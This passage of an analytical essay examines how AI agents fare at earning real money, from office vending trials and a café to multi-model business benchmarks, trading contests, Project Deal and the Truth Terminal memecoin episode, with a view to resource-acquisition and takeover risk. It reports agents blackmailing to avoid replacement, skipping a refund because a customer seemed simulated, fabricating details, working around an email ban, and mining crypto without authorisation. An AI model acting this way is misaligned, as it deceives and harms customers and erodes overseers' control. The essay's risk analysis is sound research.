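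| Who carried out the work? | Andon Labs' staff bought and restocked the goods | Two employees | Baristas |
| Who has custody? | Humans, who completed every purchase | Luna spends on a company card | Mona spends a budget from Andon Labs |
| Who can stop the agent? | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| Who pays for the computing? | The operators | Andon Labs, as the shop loses money | Andon Labs, as sales often don't cover it |

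The seven office machines and the Wall Street Journal trial closely match the first column. Vendo had more freedom in how it bought things, but Andon Labs still supplied it, and its users decided what to ask for.

Between 2025 and 2026 the agents gained more freedom to spend. Claudius could not buy a canned drink without human approval, while Luna had a credit card. But even in Luna's trial, the freest of these, the company kept custody of the money. Luna can spend only what Andon Labs makes available, and the card's provider can cancel it.

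### What distorts the profits

The people around these businesses affect profits in both directions, which makes the balances hard to interpret.

Selling to office workers is easier in some ways. They work a few steps from the machine and can request products on Slack, so the agent doesn't have to advertise or guess what they want. But some are software engineers who try to trick the agent, usually several times a day at each site, according to Andon Labs. An agent running a vending machine at a railway station would have to attract its own customers, but few of them would try tricks such as forging a staff profile to get a cheap laptop.

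In the café's first weeks, publicity brought in visitors that an ordinary new café would not have had. Publicity also attracts people who want to test the agent or watch it fail, and they take up its attention without buying much. Once the novelty wears off, the agent may have too much stock and too many staff for its remaining customers.

The operator's help mostly raises profits. Andon Labs bought the etching machine, blocked the MacBook orders and talked agents out of bad ideas. But the operator also lowers profits in ways a ruthless owner would avoid, such as guaranteeing wages and having people check each purchase, which slows it down. It also chooses the premises, and may pick an expensive street to make the demonstration more striking.

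Whether an agent looks like a success can depend on which items the operator counts. In an invented example, an office shop reports a profit of $200 for the month. It would have made $500 if pranksters had not talked the agent into $300 of discounts that ordinary customers would not have got. But the operator also provided $400 of labour and $250 of computing for free. Subtracting these from the $500 gives a loss of $150.

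The trial also had no human-run café for comparison. A human manager with the same $21,000, street and baristas might have lost money too, though they probably wouldn't have bought 3,000 gloves. Running an identical café under a human manager would help separate the agent's mistakes from bad luck, but it would double the cost of the trial.

A café is also an unlikely way for an AI system to raise money in secret, because it needs premises, staff and inspections, and makes little profit even when a human runs it well. Mona's losses are therefore mainly evidence that a 2026 agent struggled to manage a café's stock and staff.

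### Why Andon Labs runs real businesses

Andon Labs says it has spent about two years studying when AI systems will be able to acquire real-world resources on their own. "Why we built Pion" traces the company's work to tests of dangerous abilities, such as disabling safeguards or running large phishing campaigns. The ability that worried the company most was running a business and collecting real resources. It began with simulations in late 2024, when Claude Sonnet 3.5 tried to contact the FBI to report that someone had hacked its simulated bank account. As the scores rose, the company decided that simulations were not enough and asked to put a real machine in Anthropic's office.

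According to the essay, such businesses could make goods cheaper and create new kinds of company if humans supervise them and the models share human goals, but models with other goals could spend their earnings on those goals.

The company also has a commercial interest in the results. It ran its own businesses on its platform, Pion, and in September 2026 it opened a waiting list for outside customers. An agent on Pion can have email, a telephone, banking, a web browser and a secure place to run programs, and a customer can give it an existing business or an idea for a new one. Profitable shops would advertise Pion, alarming ones would create demand for the company's safety evaluations, and even shops that lose money bring the company news coverage.

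The results can still be accurate. Andon Labs itself reported the $1 Cybertruck and the $49,000 of free credit, and it says that the shop and café lose money. But its predictions deserve more caution than its records. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune in June 2026 that he didn't think humans could do much better than an agent at running a vending machine. He estimated that AI could run something like Walmart in two years and health care in five. Five months later, the café was making fewer than 10 sales on most days.

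Pion will make oversight harder as well. In 2025, there were only seven machines, so Andon Labs' staff could read almost every conversation between an agent and a customer. They already relied on other AI models to check the rest of what the agents wrote, and those models often lacked the context to tell whether an agent was lying. *Andon Labs*, a profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, calls safety from human oversight "a mirage", although a human check had stopped the $5 MacBook orders.

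Andon Labs accepts that large numbers of unattended businesses would cause more accidents, and it argues that strong automatic monitoring has to be in place first. Effective monitoring would let the company learn from far more businesses than its staff could watch. If the monitoring fails, Andon Labs might still be able to stop any agent on Pion but not know which ones to stop.

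## Real-money trials that compare models

The shop and the café each depended on one agent, so nobody could tell whether a different model would have done better with the same premises. Andon Labs' next trial on Pion, Make Me a Million-Bench, gave three models the same money and rules at the same time. Other organisations have set models against one another in trading, fundraising and haggling.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

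Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each opened five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 for each business. Every business had a US bank account, a debit card, Stripe payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and the agent running it could create helper agents. The agents came up with their own products, built websites and advertised to strangers.

Faisal lists four rules. The agents could not use cold outreach, which means contacting people who haven't asked to hear from a business. They had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours. They also had to sell something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot, which ruled out the product that costs an agent least to make.

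Faisal says the trial allowed no human help, but also reports that Astra filed 21 requests for human help and that Neon did some tasks itself that the other two passed to a human. People probably stayed out of the business decisions but were available for chores such as signing up for a website.

Andon Labs published the sales and the loss for each business:

| Model | Result of each business | Mean | Median | Sales | Revenue |
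|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | −$18, −$30, −$64, −$81, −$254 | −$89 | −$64 | 0 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −$95, −$104, −$134, −$177, −$503 | −$203 | −$134 | 11 | $698 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | −$130, −$265, −$273, −$303, −$311 | −$256 | −$273 | 1 | $128 |

Together the businesses lost $2,742, or 18% of the $15,000 they started with. Fable spent roughly $1,711, Neon $1,410 and Astra $447, estimated by adding each model's revenue to its losses. Fable got back 41 cents for every dollar it spent, and Neon 9 cents.

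Nearly all of Fable's revenue came from two mundane products that buyers needed urgently. It sold four energy-code reports, which builders need for permits, for $316 in total, and two orders of funeral programmes for $338 in total. The funeral business also made the largest loss of the fifteen businesses, spending about $841 to bring in $338. It accounts for half of Fable's total loss, which is why Fable's mean is so much worse than its median.

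Five businesses per model aren't enough to establish the whole ranking. Comparing each Astra business with each Neon business gives 25 pairs, and Astra's lost less in 24 of them. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time, so Astra's lead over Neon is probably real. Astra beat Fable in 21 of 25 pairs, and Fable beat Neon in 18 of 25. Equally good models would produce splits at least that uneven about 10% and 31% of the time, respectively.

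### Why doing nothing would have won

An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have scored $0 and beaten all fifteen businesses. Astra came closest to this, spending an average of $65 per business on advertising. Andon Labs said Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy." According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs thought Astra had reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data.

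The pessimism was justified, since neither of the models that spent more got its money back, but the short deadline made it much easier to justify. Suppose testing a business idea costs $200 in advertising, and one idea in ten leads to a business that clears $100 a day. With three days left, the test brings in $30 on average and loses $170, so an agent would be right to refuse it. With a year left, the test brings in $3,650 on average, and refusing it would be a serious mistake.

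The best result also matters more than the average when judging danger, because an agent trying to gather resources could open many businesses, close the failures and expand the one that worked. None of the fifteen businesses made a profit, but if each had a 10% chance of doing so, there would still be about a 21% chance that none did. The average business lost $183, so an agent that succeeded once in ten attempts would need about $1,650 from that success to cover the nine failures, which isn't much for a working business.

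Fable may have been fairly close to breaking even. Faisal reports that all twelve sales came through Google Ads and that Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, against about 4% for a typical business run by people. Eleven sales at 1.7% imply about 650 clicks. At 4%, those clicks would have brought in about $1,640, close to the $1,711 that Fable spent, although the extra orders would have cost something to fulfil. Andon Labs concluded that the models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close, and this calculation supports that view if computing costs are ignored.

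The published losses leave out the cost of computing. If each MMM-Bench business needed about $400 of computing, as each agent in the Bottleneck Labs trial did, the average loss would rise from $183 to about $583. Fable's revenue averaged $140 per business, so even with free advertising it would have had to sell several times as much to fund itself.

### Seven agents that could email anyone

Bottleneck Labs gave its agents fewer rules. Each had $300, an unlocked computer and a bank account, and was told to make as much money as it could. The agents were free to email strangers, and they sent 2,797 emails in three days.

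Grok 4.5 started a CV-rewriting service for job seekers. It found 373 email addresses in a thread where people looking for work had posted their details, and offered each person a free check followed by a paid rewrite. Some replied asking it to stop, and one started a public discussion to ask who else was getting about three of these emails a day. After the email service cut it off, Grok sent its offers as Stripe invoices, as Qwen 3.8 had, though Bottleneck Labs counted only $81 of them.

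The only money to arrive was $5 that Grok paid itself. At a rate of one sale per thousand emails, the agents would have made about three sales, so the true rate was probably lower. Qwen did get help from one stranger, who recommended its software-checking service on X in exchange for a free report.

Nearly all of the agents chose to sleep for most of the trial, and Muse slept for more than 40 hours without a break. Sleeping uses little computing, so it may have been a sensible choice for an agent with no customers, but a person with a failing business and two days left would probably try something else.

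The agents made $0 in revenue, but their websites had only 11 genuine visitors. Even at Fable's conversion rate of 1.7%, 11 visitors would produce a sale less than a fifth of the time. The agents failed to attract visitors, and the $0 is little evidence of whether more visitors would have bought what they were selling.

An earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, started with a working product. The model took over an iPhone app with 61 users and had 24 hours to make it grow. It made several worthwhile changes to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach new users, but ended with only 66 users and no new revenue. Its cash fell from $350 to $250.50, but the total loss was $447, most of which was presumably the cost of computing.

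### Trading with real money

A trader doesn't have to find customers, because an exchange matches it with someone to trade with. Markets can also absorb far more money than a vending machine can. An agent with real trading skill would therefore be more worrying than one that runs a profitable shop, because it could keep reinvesting its profits for much longer.

In its Alpha Arena trial in late 2025, the company Nof1 gave each of six models $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a price with borrowed money. After about two and a half weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four had lost heavily, and GPT-5 had lost more than 60% of its money.

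Luck could easily explain Qwen's win, though news reports treated Qwen as the best trader. The models made large bets, and their six returns had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of about 35 percentage points. Suppose six models were only guessing, and their returns were independent and followed a bell curve with an average of zero and the same spread. At least one of them would then match or beat Qwen's 22% gain about 84% of the time.

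Investors measure skill with the Sharpe ratio, which is a trader's average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those yearly returns. For a trader with Sharpe ratio S, the number of years before the average is likely to stand clearly above zero (by two standard errors) is about:

(2 ÷ S)²

A Sharpe ratio of 1 is good for a professional trader and takes about four years to confirm, while a ratio of 2 takes one year. A trial of two and a half weeks could confirm a model's skill only if its ratio were more than 9, which hardly any honest trader has ever sustained.

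Nof1 ran a second contest in November 2025, using American shares and several sets of rules at once. This design was better because a model that does well under all the rules is less likely to have succeeded through one lucky bet. An unreleased version of xAI's Grok came first with an average gain of about 12%, and Qwen did not repeat its win. But all the sets of rules covered the same few weeks of the same market, so a model that guessed the market's direction correctly would have done well under most of them.

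Heavy losses are easier to interpret than gains. A model that loses more than half its money in under three weeks has taken far too much risk, however well it predicts prices. An agent trying to secretly build up funds would go broke quickly if it traded like that.

### Raising money in public

The AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, lets the public watch several agents work together over the internet. In spring 2025, four agents had to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. They raised about $2,000 in a month, more than any model earned in MMM-Bench, although models in 2025 were far weaker.

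The audience explains much of the difference. Viewers could follow the agents and talk to them, and some who enjoyed the show gave money. Many donors presumably wanted to support a good charity or an amusing experiment, and would not have given the same sum to an unknown agent raising money to rent a server. The money also went to charity, so the agents never held it.

In a later contest, each agent ran its own online shop for T-shirts and similar goods, and Claude Opus 4 won. The sums were small, and the shops had an audience that an ordinary new shop would lack. Still, an AI system that people found entertaining could raise money from its fans without being any good at business.

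### Bargaining over colleagues' belongings

Claude agents did much better when Anthropic found the customers for them. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees who had things to sell, gave each a budget of $100 and had Claude interview them about what they wanted. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how their agents then advertised, haggled and agreed prices on Slack without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already owned. The employees then handed over the goods.

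Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods, though only one run led to real exchanges. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant was randomly assigned, with even odds, either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Because of this random assignment, a difference in results between the two groups is good evidence about the models.

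Participants with Opus each completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large given an average price of about $20. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bicycle when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

The people with the weaker model didn't notice, and rated their deals almost exactly as fair as the others did. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku. If people had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

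Instructions to bargain hard also made no clear difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had set higher asking prices, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after Anthropic adjusted for this. Operators may therefore gain more by paying for a better model than by telling an agent to bargain aggressively.

This is the clearest evidence in any of these trials that a more capable model gets more money out of the same situation. People might also not resist an AI earning money this way, because the losing side doesn't know it is losing. But the advantage depends on having a weaker opponent. When Opus was the seller, Haiku paid an average of $24.18 and other copies of Opus paid $18.63. If everyone could rent the best model, most of this advantage would disappear, and a dangerous system would keep it only if it were better than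 any model its customers could use.

The setting was also friendly. All the participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic made sure that they would honour the deals. The agents didn't have to prove that the goods they were selling existed, or guard against buyers reversing payments.

### Why simulated profits become real losses

Claude Fable 5.2 turned $500 into $9,628 in a simulated year of Vending-Bench 2, but lost a fifth of its money in 77 hours of MMM-Bench. The difference has several possible explanations, and they don't all have the same implications for risk.

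The length of the trials explains part of the gap. Fable's simulated profit averages $25 a day, which comes to about $80 over 77 hours. It would have earned less at the start, because an agent has to buy stock and wait for delivery before it can sell anything. Many simulated runs would probably show a loss if Andon Labs stopped them after three days. But more time doesn't always help, since the café in Stockholm was still losing money after seven months.

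A lack of customers probably explains more, because a new website starts without any, while the simulated machine comes with them. Real trials in which customers were already there have gone much better. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that after six months the vending machine in Anthropic's office was doing so well that it was "a bit boring." The agents in Project Deal also had willing buyers with money to spend, and closed 186 deals. Both trials involved real goods and money, so these models can do well in real commerce, but they do badly when they have to attract customers themselves.

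The history of the vending machine fits this explanation. According to technews, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat Andon Labs' human baseline in the original simulation in May 2025. Claudius was losing real money around then, and real machines became profitable by the end of the year. In this one case, success in the simulation came about seven months before success in the real business. Better tools and pranksters losing interest also helped the real machines become profitable, so the delay might be different for another business. Still, this case is a reason not to dismiss a simulated result just because the first real attempt fails.

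A harder simulation also narrows the gap. Most leading models struggle to run a simulated start-up for 500 days, managing pricing, marketing and budgets together. The task in Vending-Bench 2 is simpler, so MMM-Bench differs from it in difficulty as well as in the use of real money, and the published results can't separate the effects of these two differences.

Platforms' refusal to serve agents is a smaller part of the explanation. Email providers blocked Qwen and Grok, but only after they had sent hundreds of messages that almost nobody wanted. In MMM-Bench, the agents started with working bank accounts and payment systems and could buy advertising. Refusals would matter much more if an agent had to open those accounts itself.

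The ban on cold outreach seems to have done the MMM-Bench agents little harm. Bottleneck Labs allowed cold outreach, and its agents made nothing from almost 2,800 emails, while all twelve MMM-Bench sales came from advertising. The comparison is rough, because the models were different and Bottleneck Labs gave each agent less money. The 24-hour delivery rule may have done more harm. Astra applied it so strictly that it refused people who were ready to pay. One was a Santa actor, although the actor was free before the deadline.

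Scruples also hindered some of the models. Fable would not enter a false birth date on a sign-up form, calling it "a false statement about identity," and Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business. Neon twice made up a birth date and promised customers things that it didn't yet have. Neon still lost the most money, so the other two would have needed more than dishonesty to make a profit.

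An agent's scruples still matter when such a trial is used to judge danger, because they can make its earnings understate its ability. For example, an agent that refuses to lie on a form may fail to open an account it could easily have opened. Low earnings that result from this reluctance are reassuring only while the reluctance lasts. A criminal might train it out of a model, and a model that was only pretending to be reluctant could stop pretending at any time.

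### Models that know someone is testing them

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a group of humans scored 0.92. The models in the study are now more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better at recognizing tests.

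Noticing a test matters only if it changes what a model does. In one simulation, a Claude Fable model behaved worse because it thought nobody was real. It decided that it could skip a refund "because this person is simulated anyway so it doesn't hurt anyone," according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*.

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic found a difference in the opposite direction. It put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional office where the model could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an employee. The model did so in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was a test. Anthropic didn't assign these beliefs at random, so something else about the runs may explain part of the gap. But a gap this large would make a test look much safer than real use.

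Evaluation awareness is a poor explanation for the difference in profits, however. It could raise simulated earnings if it led models to cheat imaginary suppliers, but GPT-6 Astra didn't lie and still did better than the models that did, and Fable 5.2's suspicion seems to have cost it money. The effect on honesty could still be large, so safety researchers have a stronger reason to prefer a field trial when they want to know whether a model would cheat people than when they only want to know whether it can run a shop.

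Real money doesn't remove the problem either. A model that receives $1,000 and a list of rules may well suspect that it is being tested, and in MMM-Bench it would have been right. But in a field trial, an agent that withholds a refund can't excuse this on the grounds that the customer is simulated.

### Whether the scores measure what people take them to

*Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found frequent weaknesses in construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people use it to judge. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often couldn't tell whether one model was really better than another.

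The same criticism applies to MMM-Bench. Andon Labs ranks the models by average profit, but when every business loses money, the order depends heavily on how little each model spends. Astra's first place therefore doesn't show that it is the best of the three at business. Ranking by revenue would put Fable first, with more than five times as much as Neon. For someone worried about resource acquisition, Fable's eleven sales are the more important result, because an agent can learn to spend less on advertising more easily than it can learn what strangers will pay for.

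Alpha Arena has a different weakness, since its scores depend on prices that the models don't control. Project Deal provides the soundest comparison of these trials, because Anthropic assigned the models at random and ran the same market several times. Its weakness is that haggling with colleagues over items like a bicycle is very different from building up a fortune.

One cheap experiment would distinguish a lack of demand from poor salesmanship. An operator could pay for the same number of real visitors to each agent's website and compare how many bought something. If one agent sold to 1.7% of its visitors and another to 4%, about 800 visitors per agent would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. Fable paid at most about $2.60 a click, and at that price the test would cost at most about $2,100 per agent.

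## Truth Terminal and other agents in open markets

Truth Terminal attracted an audience without having to pay for it. In October 2024 the chatbot had 63,400 followers on X, the Daily Dot reported, and memecoin traders were sending money to its wallet although it had nothing to sell. An AI system that could reliably attract money this way would have little need to earn it by running a small business such as a vending machine.

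### From two chatbots to a memecoin

Andy Ayrey, whom The Information describes as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, set up two copies of Claude 3 Opus to talk to each other endlessly. He called the project Infinite Backrooms. The models built a mock religion around goatse, an obscene picture that people have used since the late 1990s to shock one another online.

Ayrey then tried to make an AI copy of himself that would keep talking to Claude. He fine-tuned Llama, a model whose weights anyone can download, on his own conversations. Pirate Wires reported that, because of a mistake in his code, most of the training data were exchanges in which something he said had made Claude refuse. The result was a rude, attention-seeking teenage version of Ayrey. He named it Truth Terminal, and it began posting on X in June 2024.

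Marc Andreessen started following the bot and joking with it, and on 9 July, three months before GOAT existed, he sent it the $50,000 in bitcoin. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reported that the grant would help pay for the bot's projects, which already included launching a token.

Around 10 October, a stranger created GOAT on Pump.fun, a website for launching memecoins. Truth Terminal promoted it immediately and, according to The Information, without prompting from Ayrey. Unchained reported that on 12 October the bot posted a wallet address where people could send it GOAT.

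Other coins followed. Fans who searched the logs of the original Claude conversations found an outline for a token called SCOOP, whose imaginary founder wanted to hold half the supply. Blockworks reported that people promptly created SCOOP and sent that share to Truth Terminal's wallet. The share was worth over $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later the same day. At the end of the month, a hacker took over Ayrey's X account and exploited the attention around the bot to promote another coin.

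GOAT peaked at $1.36 on 17 November, according to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price*. At that price, the billion units in existence were worth more than $1.3 billion. A month later they were worth $510 million, Fortune (2024) reported.

In January 2025, Ayrey announced a foundation to look after the wallet. In its first big sale, described in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*, the foundation accepted an anonymous offer for part of its Fartcoin, another memecoin, on condition that the buyer would not resell in a way that affected the market price. It used some of the proceeds to buy more GOAT. By then the wallet held more than 500 donated tokens with a quoted value of $43 million, according to CryptoRank.

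### What the tokens would fetch

In August 2026, CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* listed GOAT's price at 99% below its peak and the total supply at $14.1 million. Strangers had sent the wallet about 1.93 million units by mid-October 2024. Those units were worth about $635,000 at the time, $2.6 million at the peak and $27,000 in August 2026. The foundation later bought more GOAT, so it probably holds more than this, but those units have lost value too.

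Bitcoin rose from about $58,000 in July 2024 to about $81,000 in October 2026. If nobody has spent Andreessen's gift of bitcoin, it would be worth about $70,000, more than twice as much as the GOAT that made the bot famous.

Even at the peak, nobody could have turned the quoted values fully into cash. A coin's market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of units, and the latest price may come from a very small trade. Many memecoins trade through a pool, a program that holds a stock of the coin and a stock of dollars. In the simplest kind, the program sets prices so that the two stocks multiplied together stay constant. If the pool holds x coins and y dollars, someone who sells it n coins receives:

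y × n ÷ (x + n)

A seller can never receive more than the dollars in the pool, however many coins they sell. In June 2026, Solana Compass' *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) Coin Price* showed a market value of $10.2 million and about $523,000 in trading pools. If that $523,000 was half dollars and half GOAT, all in one simple pool, the pool held about $261,000 and 25.8 million coins. Selling the 1.93 million gifted coins would then have raised about $18,200, against a quoted value of $19,600. But if every holder had sold, they would have received about $255,000 in total, or 2.5% of the quoted market value. Ordinary exchanges would have added some buyers, but probably not enough to raise these amounts much.

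The gifted GOAT was fairly easy to sell because it was only 0.2% of the supply, but SCOOP was much harder because the wallet had received half of all the coins. To illustrate with an invented pool size, suppose a pool held a fifth of the supply when the wallet's half was worth $7 million. The pool would also have held $2.8 million in dollars, and selling the entire half would have raised $2 million. This assumes that other holders did nothing, which is unlikely. Anyone could watch the wallet's transactions, and if the bot that had inspired the coin began selling, other holders would have had a good reason to sell before it finished.

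The foundation's private sale suggests it had the same worry. The Fartcoin it kept was probably its easiest asset to sell, because the holding was less than 1% of a coin whose total value had already passed $1 billion. CryptoRank valued that holding at $7.4 million two days after the sale. Selling the wallet's assets could probably have raised several million dollars in early 2025, far less than $43 million.

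CryptoRank also reported that a large holder swapped $1.2 million of Fartcoin for GOAT soon after the announcement, and that many people linked the trade to Truth Terminal. If they were right, some of the money went from one memecoin into another, which has since lost most of its value.

### Ayrey's part

Strangers supplied almost all of the wallet's contents. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* argues that even the first grant wasn't really a gift to an AI, because Andreessen knew he was funding Ayrey. It's hard to say who had the idea for a token, because a stranger launched GOAT but the bot's plans had included a token since July.

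The bot's posts don't show who first thought of a token, because Ayrey helped choose the posts. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, he said in October that Truth Terminal wrote all its own tweets and that he had put no information into its prompts. He also told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that the model produced branching alternatives and he selected among them.

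Both statements can be true, and the second matters more than it may seem. If only one draft in twenty were good, a person choosing from 30 drafts would still find at least one good one about 79% of the time. Readers would see a consistently funny bot, even though 95% of its drafts were poor. If the bot had posted without anyone choosing among its drafts, its followers might have lost interest within a week.

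Ayrey managed Truth Terminal's wallet until the foundation took over. In late October 2024, Blockworks noted that the bot still couldn't sign transactions, so it could ask for money but not spend it. Protos pointed out that Ayrey could also change the bot's code or switch it off at any time. Ayrey, and later the foundation, was responsible for paying for its computing.

Ayrey also had money at stake. People had given him 1.25 million GOAT, worth $1.7 million at the November peak. He promised not to sell any until he had published his plans for the project, and said that trading on his inside knowledge would go against his integrity. He may well have kept his word, but because he chose the bot's posts and owned the coin it promoted, he had a reason to make the bot look independent. His account of its independence therefore needs support from other sources.

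### Moving attention or serving as a mascot

On one reading, Truth Terminal got rich by influencing people. It kept repeating an obscene joke until others took it up, and when a coin appeared, it promoted the coin without being told to. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* argues that AI companies attract plenty of attention but too little money, and that memecoins turn attention into money. Ayrey told Agnew that the model had persuaded him "to take actions on its behalf" through its humour. If so, the bot found a person who would act for it and hold its money, which it could not do itself.

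Traders may instead have been looking for the next craze and picked a talking bot as its mascot. Blockworks compared the wallet to a billboard, because anyone promoting a coin could send some to the famous address, where people watching the wallet would notice the coin's name. Many of the "gifts" were therefore cheap advertising. ChainCatcher's *What does Truth Terminal's wallet contain* adds that people were managing everything connected with the bot.

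Buyers of the GOAT token seem to have been paying partly for the belief that an AI was acting on its own. On 20 October, Truth Terminal wrote "grouops" instead of "groups". Followers suspected that a human had typed the post, and GOAT's price fell sharply, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. The typo was weak evidence of a human author, since a model trained on text containing typos can produce them too. A few days later, the price reached a record after the bot indicated that it wanted more control over its finances, Unchained reported.

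Both episodes fit the mascot reading slightly better than the attention reading, because traders cared whether the bot seemed independent, and a person imitating it well could have earned the same money. But only the attention reading explains why the craze formed around this bot when X was full of others. Its jokes were better, or at least stranger. Writing them took some ability, though it is unclear how much of it was the model's and how much was Ayrey's.

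For takeover risk, what people planned to do with the money may matter more than how the bot got it. Ayrey said that the foundation could afford to hire a team and buy GPUs, the chips that run AI models. He wanted the foundation to support the bot's "self-improvement infrastructure" and eventually make Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. Turning money into computing power and labour is difficult for an agent acting against its operator. Truth Terminal didn't have to outwit anyone, because its supporters offered to do this for it. A more capable system with hidden aims might find equally willing helpers, who would not need to know those aims.

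Neither reading gives much reason to think that Truth Terminal could repeat its success. It did not control which coins strangers launched, and its holdings could not grow through reinvestment the way a trader's might. When the craze passed, it had no product that people still wanted.

### The agents that earned nothing

A famous success is also weak evidence about AI agents in general unless somebody counts the failures. Suppose that 10,000 people each set up a bot, and each bot has a one in 10,000 chance of getting rich by luck alone. The chance that at least one of them gets rich is about 63%. Newspapers will write about that one and ignore the other 9,999, so a reader who sees only the winner will greatly overestimate what such bots can do, an error called survivorship bias.

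By late October 2024, Truth Terminal's wallet held over 300 kinds of token. Their creators had all attached them to the same bot, with the same audience, but only a handful became valuable. This suggests that the bot's fame alone was not enough to make a coin succeed.

Some agents have tried to earn money in more ordinary ways and failed. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the public log of an agent called Tally, which has $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000 honestly. A human opened its accounts and gave it a prepaid card. Tally's product is a $39 guide to running an agent like itself, so it has to sell 257 copies to reach its goal.

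Tally received 24 visitors and no orders on its second day. At that rate, about 1,440 people would visit in 60 days, and nearly 18% of them would have to buy the guide for Tally to reach its goal. At the 1.7% purchase rate Claude Fable 5.2 achieved in MMM-Bench, Tally would sell about 24 copies for roughly $950. Two days are too few to call the business a failure, but Tally found another AI-run business with a similar product that was still showing $0 after about 200 days.

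The log also describes the agent's emergency switch, a file named STOP. Tally noted that in the cloud the switch works only because Tally chooses to obey it. The limits it can't choose to ignore are the $100 on the card and the narrow permissions of its accounts.

Several other agents have done little better:

- Craft, in *I am an autonomous AI agent. 10 weeks. 2 sales. $54*, describes a business with real login details and no human choosing its daily tasks.
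- Operation Talon made 21 products and took in $29 in nine days. Its log concluded that the shortage was of visitors, not products.
- WP Multitool, in *My AI agent has been trying to make money for 15 days*, reports $0 from an agent that had a small server but could not use its owner's money or accounts.
- Product Hunt's *The Experiment Log* covers a Claude agent with a $50 limit that put up 10 listings in 48 hours. It had also earned nothing, and several online communities had turned it away.

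In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, samiopenlife reports that an agent cost $30 a day to run and earned only $50, in its second week, by building a bot for a client. Its income averaged 63 cents a day and would have to rise about 47-fold to cover its running costs.

Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* tells a much more cheerful story about what may be the same agent. It describes a Japanese project that gave six agents $600 each and left them alone. Five ran out of money, and one, called Sami, was still going five months later. But $600 lasts only 20 days at $30 a day. If this Sami is the one that wrote the accounts, it survived because somebody kept paying its bills, and none of the six was self-funding.

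*I gave my AI agent $50* reports that an agent called Earendel reached its goal of earning $750 for a computer within weeks. On the first day, it gave away a set of prompts and received $3.55 from one person who chose to pay. On the second day, its owner posted about the experiment on Reddit. The post got more than 200,000 views, and eight people paid for the free prompts. As with Truth Terminal, a human brought in much of the audience, and people were probably paying for the story as much as for the prompts.

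That story loses value as more agents use it. People would treat the thousandth AI trying to buy its own computer as spam, even if the first one charmed them. This limits how far an agent could grow by being an amusing AI. It may also explain why guides to running an agent are such a common product, since the people most interested in an AI-run business are those who want to start one.

These logs are a poor sample because they underreport both failures and successes. Most people whose agents fail never write about it. People with profitable agents have good reason to keep quiet, since anyone could copy them, and criminals have even more reason. The sample is also far too small. If one agent in 100 could support itself, a sample of seven would contain no such agent about 93% of the time. Yet one in 100 could be enough for an AI system that started thousands of copies and kept only the profitable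 ones.

Researchers could get a better count by recording every agent that received a wallet or payment account in a given month, then checking a year later how many had covered their own computing costs without gifts or help from their owners. The same method would work for memecoins linked to agents if the count included coins that had stopped trading.

### Resources that nobody asked an agent to take

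All of these agents tried to make money because somebody told them to or, in Truth Terminal's case, because people rewarded it with coins. Bostrom, by contrast, argued that agents will acquire resources as a step towards some other goal. A few reported incidents are closer to what he predicted.

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes a paper by a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team reported that during training, one of its agents unexpectedly tried to mine cryptocurrency (use computers to earn new coins) without authorisation. This doesn't show that the agent wanted money or had any plan for it. Agents try many actions in training, and this may have been one that looked alarming by chance. An attempt at mining also doesn't support the headline's claim that the agent "freed itself".

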